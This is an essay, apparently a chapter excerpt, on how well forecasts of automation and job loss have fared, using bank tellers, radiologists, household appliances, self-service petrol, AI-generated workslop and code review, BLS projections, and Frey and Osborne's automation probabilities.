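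In the invoice office described earlier, the bottleneck is the queries that clerks settle by telephone. Queries take 60 of the office's 240 weekly hours, so if clerks learn to settle them 10 per cent faster, the office saves 2.5 per cent of its paid time. If software takes over keying and matching, queries are the only work left, and the same improvement saves 10 per cent. Skill at settling queries is then more valuable, but the office needs one and a half clerks instead of six unless it has four times as many invoices to process.

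Autor warns against treating tellers as a model for other workers. A bottleneck helps only people who can do the task that creates it, and a teller who can count money but can't sell a loan is unlikely to do well in a modern bank. Pay also depends on how many other people could do the job. Autor notes that when house prices rose, so many people became estate agents that the average agent earned no more than before. Many people could also become tellers, since the job typically requires a high school diploma and brief training. Tellers' median pay was $43,030 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*.

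Companies that use AI provide some evidence for the bottleneck argument. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that firms want fewer workers in an occupation when AI can do more of its tasks on average. But if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, part of the loss disappears because workers can move their effort to the others. AI replaced labour strongly at the level of the task, but the overall effect on employment was modest because firms that adopted AI also grew. An average exposure score misses the effect of concentration because it is the same for a job in which AI can do half of every task and a job in which it can do half the tasks completely.

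### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would read X-rays and other scans better than these doctors within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years ended in November 2026. By 2025 the profession was short of people. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to a *New York Times* article by Steve Lohr in May 2025. Hinton told Lohr that his 2016 forecast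 had been too broad. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Anyone who makes that defence concedes that the task is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software did all the interpreting and nothing else changed, the radiologist's labour per scan would fall by 36 per cent, almost exactly the fall in tellers per urban branch. Whether radiologists lost work would then depend on how many more scans doctors ordered.

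When hospitals changed from film to digital images, radiologists read 27 per cent more plain X-rays and 98 per cent more CT scans in the same time. Americans did not respond by employing fewer radiologists. By Mousa's figures, the number of scans per thousand insured patients rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Few patients pay the full price of a scan, so faster results probably contributed more to the increase than lower prices did. A doctor who can get the result in an hour will order a scan that would have been useless after two days.

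It is also harder to become a radiologist than a teller. Radiologists need years of training after medical school, and training places are limited, so rising demand has mostly raised their pay rather than their number. A medical student who avoided radiology on Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up one of the best-paid careers in medicine.

These figures do not prove that radiologists' jobs are safe, because they reflect hospitals' rules and insurers' caution as well as the value of what radiologists do. In 2025, American hospitals still required a doctor to sign the reports, and often used AI as a second reader alongside one. If hospitals accept reports that no doctor has checked, software could remove well over 36 per cent of the labour, and demand for scans would have to grow much faster to make up for it. People may also eventually have all the scans they can use, as happened with cloth.

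### When customers stop coming to the counter

In the bank tellers' case, customers came to need the branch less. Oks argues that cash machines did some of a teller's tasks but customers still came to the branch, while phones removed the reason to come. On this account, a job ends when people no longer need the task, and a machine that only does the task may leave the job in place. Schickling (2026) makes much the same case in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, writing that cash machines automated a task and mobile banking automated most of the trip to the bank. In 2007, 36 per cent of customers called the branch their main way of banking, and by 2025 only 9 per cent did.

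Oks's figures for tellers are sound. The FRED series shows that the number of full-time tellers fell 51 per cent, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. The series covers only full-time employees and is noisy because it comes from a household survey, but a broader count shows a similar decline. CUInsight's *Is this the death of the teller?* gives the official total of full-time and part-time jobs as 520,500 in 2014, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 339,200 for 2025. That is a fall of 35 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for full-time tellers over the same years. The number of full-time tellers has recently recovered slightly, to 183,000 in 2025.

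In the mid-2010s the Bureau predicted that the number of teller jobs would fall by about 40,000 over ten years, to around 480,000 in 2024. The actual loss by 2025 was more than four times that. Experts in the 1970s had greatly overestimated how many tellers would be replaced by a machine that did their work, but the Bureau underestimated the losses at a time when customers were already finding other ways to bank.

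The timing fits Oks's story only roughly. The number of full-time tellers fell by 168,000 between 2010 and 2022, but about 100,000 of that came in two one-year drops, one from 2010 to 2011, after the financial crisis, and the other from 2020 to 2021, during the pandemic. For several years in between, the number barely moved, although smartphones were spreading fast. The pandemic closed counters for reasons unrelated to phones. Hovet (2024), in *Too Many Tellers Or Too Few Transactions?*, reports that the average branch handled 37 per cent fewer transactions in 2023 than in 2019. Phones probably explain why the customers did not come back.

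Customers had also begun visiting branches less long before they had smartphones. About five years after the number of branches began to shrink, the trade publication The Financial Brand reported that branch transactions had fallen by 45 per cent since 1992, with only about a third of that fall coming in the latest four years. Cash machines, card payments and telephone banking had each replaced some visits. The difference between automating a task and removing the need for it is therefore partly a matter of degree, because a customer who got cash from a supermarket cash machine did not need to visit the branch either.

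Banks had other reasons to close branches. They had opened a great many, including 14 that Fortune (2016) found in an eight-block stretch near Penn Station in Manhattan. An analyst estimated that a traditional branch cost $2 million to $4 million to set up and $200,000 to $400,000 a year to run, though one sceptic told the magazine that the case for branches being obsolete was "substantially overstated". Mergers helped to cut the number of American banks by nearly half between 2000 and 2020, and the buyers tended to close branches that overlapped with their own, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2021). The journal belongs to the American Bankers Association, which has an interest in presenting closures as harmless, but its account is consistent with saturation, since closures were concentrated in well-off, mainly urban areas that already had plenty of branches. Schickling also cites a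 federal act of 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink, which let customers do more of their banking without visiting a branch.

These causes work together, so it is hard to say how many closures each one caused. A bank with three branches in one neighbourhood might have kept them all if customers had still been queuing, and it might have kept a branch with few customers if that had been the only one in town. Phones are the most likely reason that so many teller jobs disappeared so widely, but they were not the only cause.

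A larger problem with Oks's claim as a general rule is that jobs can disappear while people still need the task as much as ever. Americans did not stop eating when machines took over most farm work, or stop wearing clothes when the cotton mills shed their workers. In both cases output kept growing, but not fast enough to offset the fall in labour per unit. Under the labour formula, a job can disappear because output collapses, as it did at the bank counter, or because demand grows too slowly to offset the gains in productivity. Oks's rule covers only the first case, so a forecaster who relied on it in 1950 would have wrongly expected textile jobs to be secure for as long as people wore clothes.

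The teller's job has not ended so far. The Bureau projects that there will be 294,500 tellers in 2035, 13 per cent fewer than in 2025. It expects online banking to lead to more branch closures and the remaining branches to employ fewer tellers, partly because newer cash machines will issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes. Some tellers may therefore still lose their jobs to cash machines in the next decade.

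## Work that moves to other people

A cash machine counts the notes, but the customer types in the request, which a teller used to do, so part of the teller's work has passed to someone the bank does not pay. Forecasters tend to overlook such transfers because they ask which worker a machine will replace, but not who will do the work it leaves over. As a result, the person they expected to have more free time can get extra work, and people they never mentioned can lose work.

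### Washing machines and laundresses

Between 1920 and 1960 most American homes acquired a modern stove, a refrigerator, a vacuum cleaner and a washing machine, all of which were supposed to save the housewife labour. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* that household technology mainly replaced work done by men, children and servants. With a gas stove nobody had to chop and haul wood, and with a tap nobody had to carry water, but the housewife usually still had to cook and clean.

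Laundry is the clearest example in Cowan's *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in Invention & Technology. Early in the twentieth century many households, including some very poor ones, paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial steam laundry. The electric washer replaced both, because a family paid for the machine once and paid the housewife nothing. Women who had always done their own washing used the machine to wash more. Men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt had to be washed, and housewives began changing two sheets a week instead of one. The average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. As with cloth in the nineteenth century, each item took less labour, but people wanted many more items.

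The evidence about servants is weaker. The number of servants in the United States fell from about 1.85 million in 1910, or 91 for every thousand households, to about 1.41 million in 1920, or 58 for every thousand. General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid, since it would not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. But affordable models had reached the shops only around 1910, and even in 1926 only about half the households in Zanesville, Ohio, owned one. New immigration laws in the 1920s also cut off the main supply of servants. The shortage of maids may have been at least as much a cause of vacuum cleaner sales as a result of them.

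Researchers also disagree about whether housewives' total hours stayed the same. Cowan put them at 50 to 60 a week throughout the century, or about 35 for women with full-time jobs. Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) had reported that women outside the labour force spent as much time on housework as such women had fifty years before, though employed women spent less. Vanek worked from published tables of diaries that the US Department of Agriculture had collected from homemakers between 1924 and 1932. In *Housework now takes much less time* (2016), Gershuny and Harms compared the surviving diaries themselves with modern ones and rejected the claim that the hours had not fallen.

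Valerie Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated that women of prime working age did about 6 hours less unpaid household work a week in 1965 than in 1900. By 2005 they did another 12 hours less. Men of the same ages did 13 hours more in 2005 than in 1900. By these estimates, women saved fairly little time in the decades when the main appliances arrived and much more after 1965, when many more of them had paid jobs.

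More wives taking jobs would explain part of the later fall in housework hours, even without new machines. Suppose a full-time housewife does 55 hours of housework a week and a wife with a job does 35, in line with Cowan's figures. The share of married women in the labour force rose from 25 per cent in 1950 to 50 per cent in 1980. That rise would have cut the average from 50 hours to 45 even if neither group had changed its habits.

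Work also moved between households. From 1900 to 1930, single women with jobs did about seven hours of housework a week, because most of them lived with their families or in boarding houses, where a mother or a landlady did the rest. By 1965 they did 17 hours, according to NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, a summary of Ramey's research. A forecast that appliances would reduce housework for all women would have been wrong about this group.

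The machines took the drudgery out of housework, and Cowan believed this allowed many women to also hold a paid job without ruining their health.

### Managers who do their own typing

Forecasts that word processors would replace typists were right about the typists, but the typing still had to be done, and managers and professionals began typing their own letters and reports. In *Office Productivity* (1996), the economist Peter Sassone studied how office workers divided their time between 1985 and 1994, using work logs kept by 1,719 employees in 20 departments of five large American corporations. He classified each task by the most junior person who could reasonably do it, so a manager photocopying a report counted as doing support work.

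Managers spent only 30 per cent of their time on work that needed a manager. Senior professionals, such as experienced engineers, spent 19 per cent of theirs on administrative support, or about seven and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Support workers spent 82 per cent of their time on the work they were hired to do. Sassone calculated that a typical department could do the same work with a payroll about 15 per cent smaller if it wasted less time and had more support staff and fewer managers and professionals.

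One of his explanations is that many firms paid for their computers by cutting support staff. He built a model of an office with four managers, 20 professionals and 12 support workers, in which every hour of managerial or professional work creates two hours of support work. Nobody can skip the support work, so when there are too few support workers, the managers and professionals do it. The office has 1,440 paid hours a week, of which 192 are unproductive and 48 go to management. If *P* is the number of hours of professional work, the support work takes 2 × (48 + *P*) hours, and everything has to fit into the week:

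*P* + 2 × (48 + *P*) + 48 + 192 = 1,440

This gives 368 hours of professional work. The table shows what happens when the office dismisses half its support workers.

| | Support workers | Professional work, hours a week | Annual payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 368 | $2.26 million |
| Half the support staff leave | 6 | 296 | $2.08 million |
| Half leave, and computers make all support work 25 per cent faster | 6 | 349 | $2.08 million |

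Even with the faster computers, the office does 5 per cent less professional work than before. Computers would have to speed up support work by about 35 per cent to make up for the missing staff.

Sassone calls such cuts the wrong decision, but his figures for the last case don't clearly show that. The office pays 8 per cent less for 5 per cent less professional work, so each hour of that work costs slightly less than before, at least before counting the cost of the computers. Without the faster computers, each hour costs about 14 per cent more. His logs also cover only one period in each department, so they show that professionals were doing support work but not how much they had done before the computers came. He bases the link to staff cuts on his observations and conversations with managers, and offers it as one hypothesis among several. Managers' habit of controlling the number of staff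 instead of the wage bill would also encourage them to dismiss the lowest-paid workers.

### Customers at the petrol pump

In the 1970s no affordable machine could move between cars, find the filler cap and check the oil as a petrol station attendant did. The attendant's job was still at risk, because customers could do the work themselves. A forecaster who asked only whether a machine could do it would have wrongly called the job safe. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) point out in *Customer-Employee Substitution* that the customer is the one person certain to be present at every sale, and already knows what he or she wants. The share of American stations offering self-service rose from 8 per cent in 1972 to 80 per cent in 1997.

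Basker and her co-authors used census records of individual gas stations from 1977 to 1992 to estimate how many attendants full-service and self-service stations needed. Self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants if they filled the tanks and three if the drivers did. Switching to self-service therefore raised measured sales per attendant from 175,000 gallons to about 233,000, though no attendant was working any faster. Employment figures reflected the lost job but not the work drivers took over, so official statistics overstated the growth in productivity.

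Some of the saving in labour was real, because an attendant has to wait between cars and a driver does not. Filling the tank themselves took drivers little extra time, since they had to wait anyway while an attendant did it, and they paid less. In part of Massachusetts in 1987, full service cost 6 to 10 per cent more a gallon. The spread of self-service also depended on the law. New Jersey and Oregon had banned it around 1950, and where bans applied, fewer than 5 per cent of pumps were self-service, compared with 70 per cent elsewhere.

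American shops had done something similar with the car decades earlier. As more housewives learned to drive, grocers, bakers and butchers stopped delivering, and doctors stopped visiting patients at home. Invention & Technology quotes a time-use expert who estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week driving and shopping, up from less than two hours in the 1920s. Self-checkouts, airport kiosks and banking by phone have since moved other work to customers.

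### AI and the people who check its work

Generative AI makes text and computer code easy to produce, but someone, often the user, still has to check whether they are right. Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, in which 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. A forecaster can easily allow for the time spent checking, because the same person saves the time and does the checking.

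Senders can also skip the checking and leave it to the reader. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for faults in generative AI and reported them. The median report was 16 words long without AI help and 52 words long with it. Of 160 reports submitted in sessions where an AI tool could write the draft, people sent 150 without changing a word. The longer reports may have been more useful, but one participant admitted to spending little time thinking about them.

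"Workslop" is AI output that looks finished but lacks substance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a 2025 survey, conducted with a Stanford laboratory, of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Forty per cent had received workslop in the past month, and they spent an average of two hours dealing with each case. These figures may be too high, because BetterUp sells coaching to employers and the workers had to guess which documents came from AI.

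Microsoft sells AI tools and so has the opposite commercial interest, but its employees made the same complaint. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,534 of them what counted as good or bad practice when a colleague used AI on work that reached them. Of about 990 usable replies, 187 (19 per cent) described senders who left work for the reader, for example by not checking what they sent or by making documents needlessly long. Because the question was open, this figure includes only people who thought to mention the problem and may understate how many had met it.

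*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a study at the programming-tools company JetBrains, reports that technical staff who used AI coding agents estimated their own saving at a median of 10 hours a week. Of the 299 employees who answered a separate question, 55 per cent had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they lost a mean of 1.6 hours a week to it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that readers lose far less time than senders save. But people judge their own savings badly. In a randomised trial cited in the paper, programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools and believed they had been faster. Team leads were also more likely than other staff to have handled suspected AI-generated material, at 73 per cent compared with 50 per cent.

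Studies of open-source software, which volunteers and company employees write together in public, show the same shift of work towards experienced people. In 2021 GitHub launched a preview of Copilot, an early AI programming assistant that supported only some programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's projects in those languages with its projects in others. The least active contributors proposed 17.7 per cent more changes. The core developers, who decide what to accept, reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and made 19 per cent fewer changes of their own. Today's agents are far more capable, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. Still, a forecast that Copilot would free experts from routine work would have been wrong for these projects.

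Having AI check the work as well did not solve the problem. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after GitHub introduced an AI code reviewer in 2025. Projects handled human contributions faster but received many more submissions. Human contributions later declined, but bot contributions stayed high and took longer to review. Maintainers ended up with more work, which gives projects a reason to do without human reviewers.

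Journals have a similar difficulty. Achim reports that major publishers are receiving around 20 per cent more papers a year and that editors struggle to find reviewers. If submissions kept growing at that rate and total reviewing time stayed the same, the time available per paper would halve in less than four years.

Organisations that try to limit AI-generated submissions may shift the burden to yet another group. The software project cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were overwhelming its reviewers, so honest bug hunters lost the reward too. Around the same time, a preprint platform, where researchers post papers before journal review, made it harder to post without an endorsement. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) warns that such rules may shut out independent scholars and people new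 to a field.

### Listing everyone who does the work

A forecaster can guard against this kind of miss by listing everyone who does part of the work now, paid or unpaid, and everyone who will do the work that remains, with each person's hours. Suppose the wholesaler from the first section buys a web form instead of the scanning program, and suppliers type in their own invoices. Suppliers' staff use the form only occasionally, so they take eight minutes per invoice, while the data clerks took six.

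| Hours a week | Today | With the web form |
|---|---|---|
| Data clerks, keying | 120 | 0 |
| Account clerks, matching and queries | 120 | 120 |
| Suppliers' staff, filling in the form | 0 | 160 |
| Total | 240 | 280 |

The wholesaler halves its paid hours and the three data clerks leave, as the seller of the form promised. But the work takes 40 more hours in total, and the extra hours are spread over so many suppliers that nobody is likely to count them.

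To fill in the second column, a forecaster should look first for people whose time costs the buyer of the machine nothing, such as housewives, drivers filling their own tanks and people reading a colleague's report. The forecaster should also allow for growth in the hours, because people use more of what a machine makes easy. Someone who realised in 1920 that housewives would take over the laundresses' work would still have needed to guess how much washing there would be. Invention & Technology estimates that by the 1980s the average American housewife was washing about ten times as much by weight as her mother had.

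## How occupational forecasts have scored

Most of the misses described so far are famous, and people retell mistakes more readily than successes. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions and get 80 right. Writers later repeat 10 of the 20 misses, because they are funny or instructive, but only 4 of the 80 hits. Readers who see those 14 cases conclude that forecasters are wrong about 70% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

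Soete raised this worry about Rosenberg's inventions, and more anecdotes cannot settle it. A better test is to score forecasts that covered many occupations at once, because nobody can pick out the embarrassing ones afterwards. Forecasters only gradually began to make forecasts of this kind. Early predictions about computers and office work covered broad classes of worker, and later writers sometimes repeated them inaccurately.

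### Managers and clerks, 1958 to 1986

In 1958 two American business professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected computers to let top managers take back decisions they had delegated. As a result, some kinds of middle manager would lose autonomy, status and pay, while others would move up into top management.

Other forecasters were blunter, such as the experts of the early 1950s who, as the management writer Drucker recalled in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, said that middle management would disappear by 1980. Companies instead began hiring middle managers in large numbers at about the time of these predictions, and kept doing so for twenty years. *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) reports that middle managers' share of the American labour force has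 increased. This growth refutes that forecast, but it does not test what Leavitt and Whisler wrote about status and pay, although people often cite the two professors as if they had predicted that middle managers would disappear.

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1960 that well before 1985 machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation, including a manager's. He also expected companies to have automated their accounting, ordering and purchasing departments more thoroughly than most factories by 1985. But he did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought companies would keep using people wherever people were relatively cheaper. The number of managers grew, and American companies kept hiring clerks through the 1960s and 1970s. Simon was right about which office work was vulnerable to automation, but he expected it to be automated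 too soon.

In 1986 the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin modelled the American economy, industry by industry, to estimate how many workers of each kind it would need as computers spread. In their scenario of fastest adoption, clerical workers would fall from about 18 per cent of the workforce in 1978 to about 11 per cent in 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 per cent, on a slightly different definition, so the fall was little more than half as large as in the scenario. The model also projected a smaller share for managers, but their share grew.

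### The official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment for hundreds of occupations over ten years, then scores its own projections when the period ends. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2004 to 2014 shows that BLS correctly forecast growth or decline 82 per cent of the time. BLS was right for 78 per cent of occupations between 2008 and 2018, and it reports a score of 86 per cent for occupational groups between 2014 and 2024.

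Occupational forecasts have scored much better than the famous misses would suggest, but predicting whether an occupation will grow is easy, because most occupations grow when the economy does. If 75 of every 100 occupations grow, a forecaster who predicts growth for all of them will be right 75 per cent of the time without knowing anything about any of them. Only accuracy above that figure shows skill, and the margin may be small.

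The Bureau does worse at predicting the size of changes. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) finds that the Bureau has usually predicted the right direction but understated the change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. It projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 per cent, but the number grew by 553 per cent. It also expected employment in retail sales to be stable, but employment began to fall after 2014. Its projection for bank tellers, described earlier, had the same fault.

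Veneri (1997), an economist at the Bureau, checked its projections for 1984 to 1995. They had the right direction for all nine major groups of occupations and were within 10 per cent of actual employment for eight. The Bureau first estimates how much each industry will grow, then how the mix of occupations within each industry will change. Veneri found that the estimates of the changing mix caused the largest share of the error, as they had in earlier evaluations. New technology affects this mix most directly, as when a bank of a given size employs fewer tellers and more programmers.

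Bishop and Carter note in *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?* that some analysts in the early 1980s relied partly on Bureau of Labor Statistics projections when they predicted that technology would shift work towards lower-skilled jobs.

The Bureau has also checked occupations that other people thought were at risk from automation. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Handel (2022) found little evidence of dramatic trends among them. According to the newsletter article *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, the 11 occupations Handel followed that were thought to be at risk from AI grew by an average of 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, against a projection of 8.7 per cent. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49.4 per cent, and personal financial advisers by 30.4 per cent.

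### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The best-known forecast of this kind is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland counted more than 4,100 citations of the study by August 2019 and criticised its method in detail.

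Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations described in O\*NET, the government database of tasks, and picked the 70 whose prospects they felt most confident about. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning experts read the descriptions and judged whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all the tasks in each job, given enough data. They gave a one, for yes, to 37 occupations, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers and accountants, and a zero, for no, to the other 33, including surgeons, plumbers, childcare workers and physicists.

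The next step was to explain the labels by nine traits that O\*NET scores for each occupation. Frey and Osborne chose traits that stood for three kinds of work they thought machines did badly:

- for perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces;
- for creativity, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- for social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

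A machine-learning model then estimated how the nine scores related to the 70 labels. It reproduced about 61 of them, going by the accuracy figures in Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

Frey and Osborne used the model to estimate a probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations, including 0.99 for telemarketers and 0.047 for mathematicians. They classed occupations at 0.7 or above as high risk. These occupations accounted for 47 per cent of employment in 2010.

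The whole procedure depends on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland doubt that the experts knew the jobs well. The experts labeled accountants automatable, though the tasks listed for accountants include interviewing staff and advising managers on how a business is run. They also labeled jobs on the condition that enough data was available, which left out some of the work, because collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Walsh had 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists label the same 70 occupations. On average, the AI researchers thought 31 were at risk and the roboticists 29. Readers of a news website, who were mostly not experts, gave a median of 37, the same number as Frey and Osborne.

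The share of jobs counted as high-risk also depends on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland found that it would be 64 per cent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 per cent with a cut-off of 0.9.

Other researchers used the same labels with survey data on what individual workers do, and concluded that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. They thought the difference arose because people in the same occupation do different tasks. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), who asked 35 Austrian experts about 100 common occupations for *The Future of Employment Revisited*, attribute it mainly to the choice of statistical model. Suppose six experts in ten think machines will take over a job. Recording the majority view as a one trains the model to treat such jobs as almost certain to go, while recording the average gives 0.6, which is below the threshold for high risk. For ten such occupations, the first method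 may put all ten at high risk and the second none, although the experts' opinions are the same.

### Five years after the forecast

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment changes in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment rose by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk group and by about 10.9 per cent in all the others. Growth in the high-risk group does not contradict Frey and Osborne, because they were estimating what machines could do over an unspecified number of years. They had written in advance, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

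Coelli and Borland accept this, so they set an easier test and asked only whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly than others. At first sight they had, since an occupation with a probability of one grew about 6.6 percentage points less than an occupation with a probability of zero.

Economists already had a simpler way to predict the same thing. Since 2003 many have sorted jobs by whether the work is routine, meaning it follows rules clear enough to program, and whether it is mental or manual. Between 2013 and 2018 routine mental jobs, which are mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 per cent, while the other three groups each grew by 11 or 12 per cent. When Coelli and Borland took these four groups into account, the gap associated with Frey and Osborne's probabilities shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, which could easily be chance. The four groups alone explained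 8.2 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations, and adding the probabilities raised this to 8.4 per cent.

Frey and Osborne's reply is weaker against this result. They expected computers to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and claimed that the older framework was inadequate for the new technology. If their probabilities had captured something about machine learning that the idea of routine work missed, the probabilities should have helped explain which occupations grew. Still, five years is only a quarter to a half of the period they had in mind, and strong growth in American employment at the time may have hidden some displacement.

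Coelli and Borland found that Frey and Osborne's model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that needed dexterity, although Frey and Osborne believed that dexterity protected a job. The model had learned this pattern from its labels, which marked many hands-on jobs as automatable. Employment between 2013 and 2018 fitted Frey and Osborne's belief better than their model, since jobs that required little perception and manipulation grew more slowly than those that required a moderate amount. Frey and Osborne also put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

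Checks with other data give similar results. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), a study for the European Union's agency for vocational training, looked at Ireland from 2013 to 2018. The occupations that Frey and Osborne's experts had labelled fully automatable did worse than those they had labelled safe. But the first group's share of employment fell by just 2 per cent on average, and almost 40 per cent of its occupations gained share. A 2018 report by the Irish government's advisers on skills had applied a five-year timescale to Frey and Osborne's estimates of technical potential and put the number of jobs at stake at 46,000.

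*Oops*, an article by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours automation, compares occupations' risk scores with their job losses from 2013 to 2021. The correlation was 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest risk scores, rose by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9 per cent. The article leads with these two occupations, which shows how misses can become famous even when the overall relationship is weak but in the right direction.

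### From 2019 to 2024

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) extended the test into the period of generative AI in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper published that July by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They started with 80 occupations, the 40 in which people seemed most able to use Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot for their work and the 40 in which people seemed least able. The researchers matched 70 of these with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and tracked employment.

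| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | Telemarketers, −51% | Models, +131% |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | Production workers' helpers, −45% | Personal financial advisers, +29% |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | Mathematicians, −16% | Prosthodontists (dentists who replace teeth), +55% |

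Occupations that Frey and Osborne thought safe grew more than the rest. The high-risk group fell by less than the moderate group, but only because it includes people who work as models, a small occupation whose numbers more than doubled. Without them, the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6 per cent on average, the same as the moderate group. These are simple averages, so customer service representatives, who number in the millions, count no more than embalmers.

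The table also covers only seventy occupations, a tenth of Frey and Osborne's list. Broady and colleagues took them from the two ends of the Copilot ranking, so the table leaves out the large middle. The pandemic disrupted employment early in the period. Jobs with little use for Copilot, many of them manual, lost 9.5 per cent of their workers between 2019 and 2020.

Employment in the jobs where AI was most useful grew by 4 per cent over the five years, from about 8.3 million people to 8.6 million. Large occupations count for more in this total. American employment as a whole grew by roughly 5 per cent, so by 2024 AI had made little visible difference to these jobs taken together. The figures end that year, when companies were just starting to use AI, and employment in the group slipped slightly in the final year.

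Interpreters and translators show how much a forecast's score depends on the dates used. Handel found them among the fastest-growing of the supposedly endangered occupations, with employment up by almost half by 2018. Broady and colleagues found that it fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so a forecast of decline that looked wrong in 2018 was worth reassessing in 2024.

Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 0.99 probability of computerisation, and the occupation halved in size, but the law was probably responsible for much of the loss. The occupation had already shrunk by 50 per cent between 2008 and 2018, when regulators were clamping down on nuisance calls.

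### Mathematics before truck driving

Forecasts of what machines would be able to do are better tested by comparing the order in which experts expected AI to master various activities with the order in which it did. A count of workers cannot show whether those forecasts were right.

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks and jobs (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For each one, the table gives the year by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could do it.

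| Activity | Expected by | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks run on some routes, but people drive most trucks |
| Working as a retail salesperson | 2031 | People still do most of this work |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest | 2050 | AI did it by late 2025 |
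| Proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | About 2060 | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis |

The researchers expected truck driving to be automated about three decades before mathematical research, but the order was reversed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's AI, Claude, had found the proof ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

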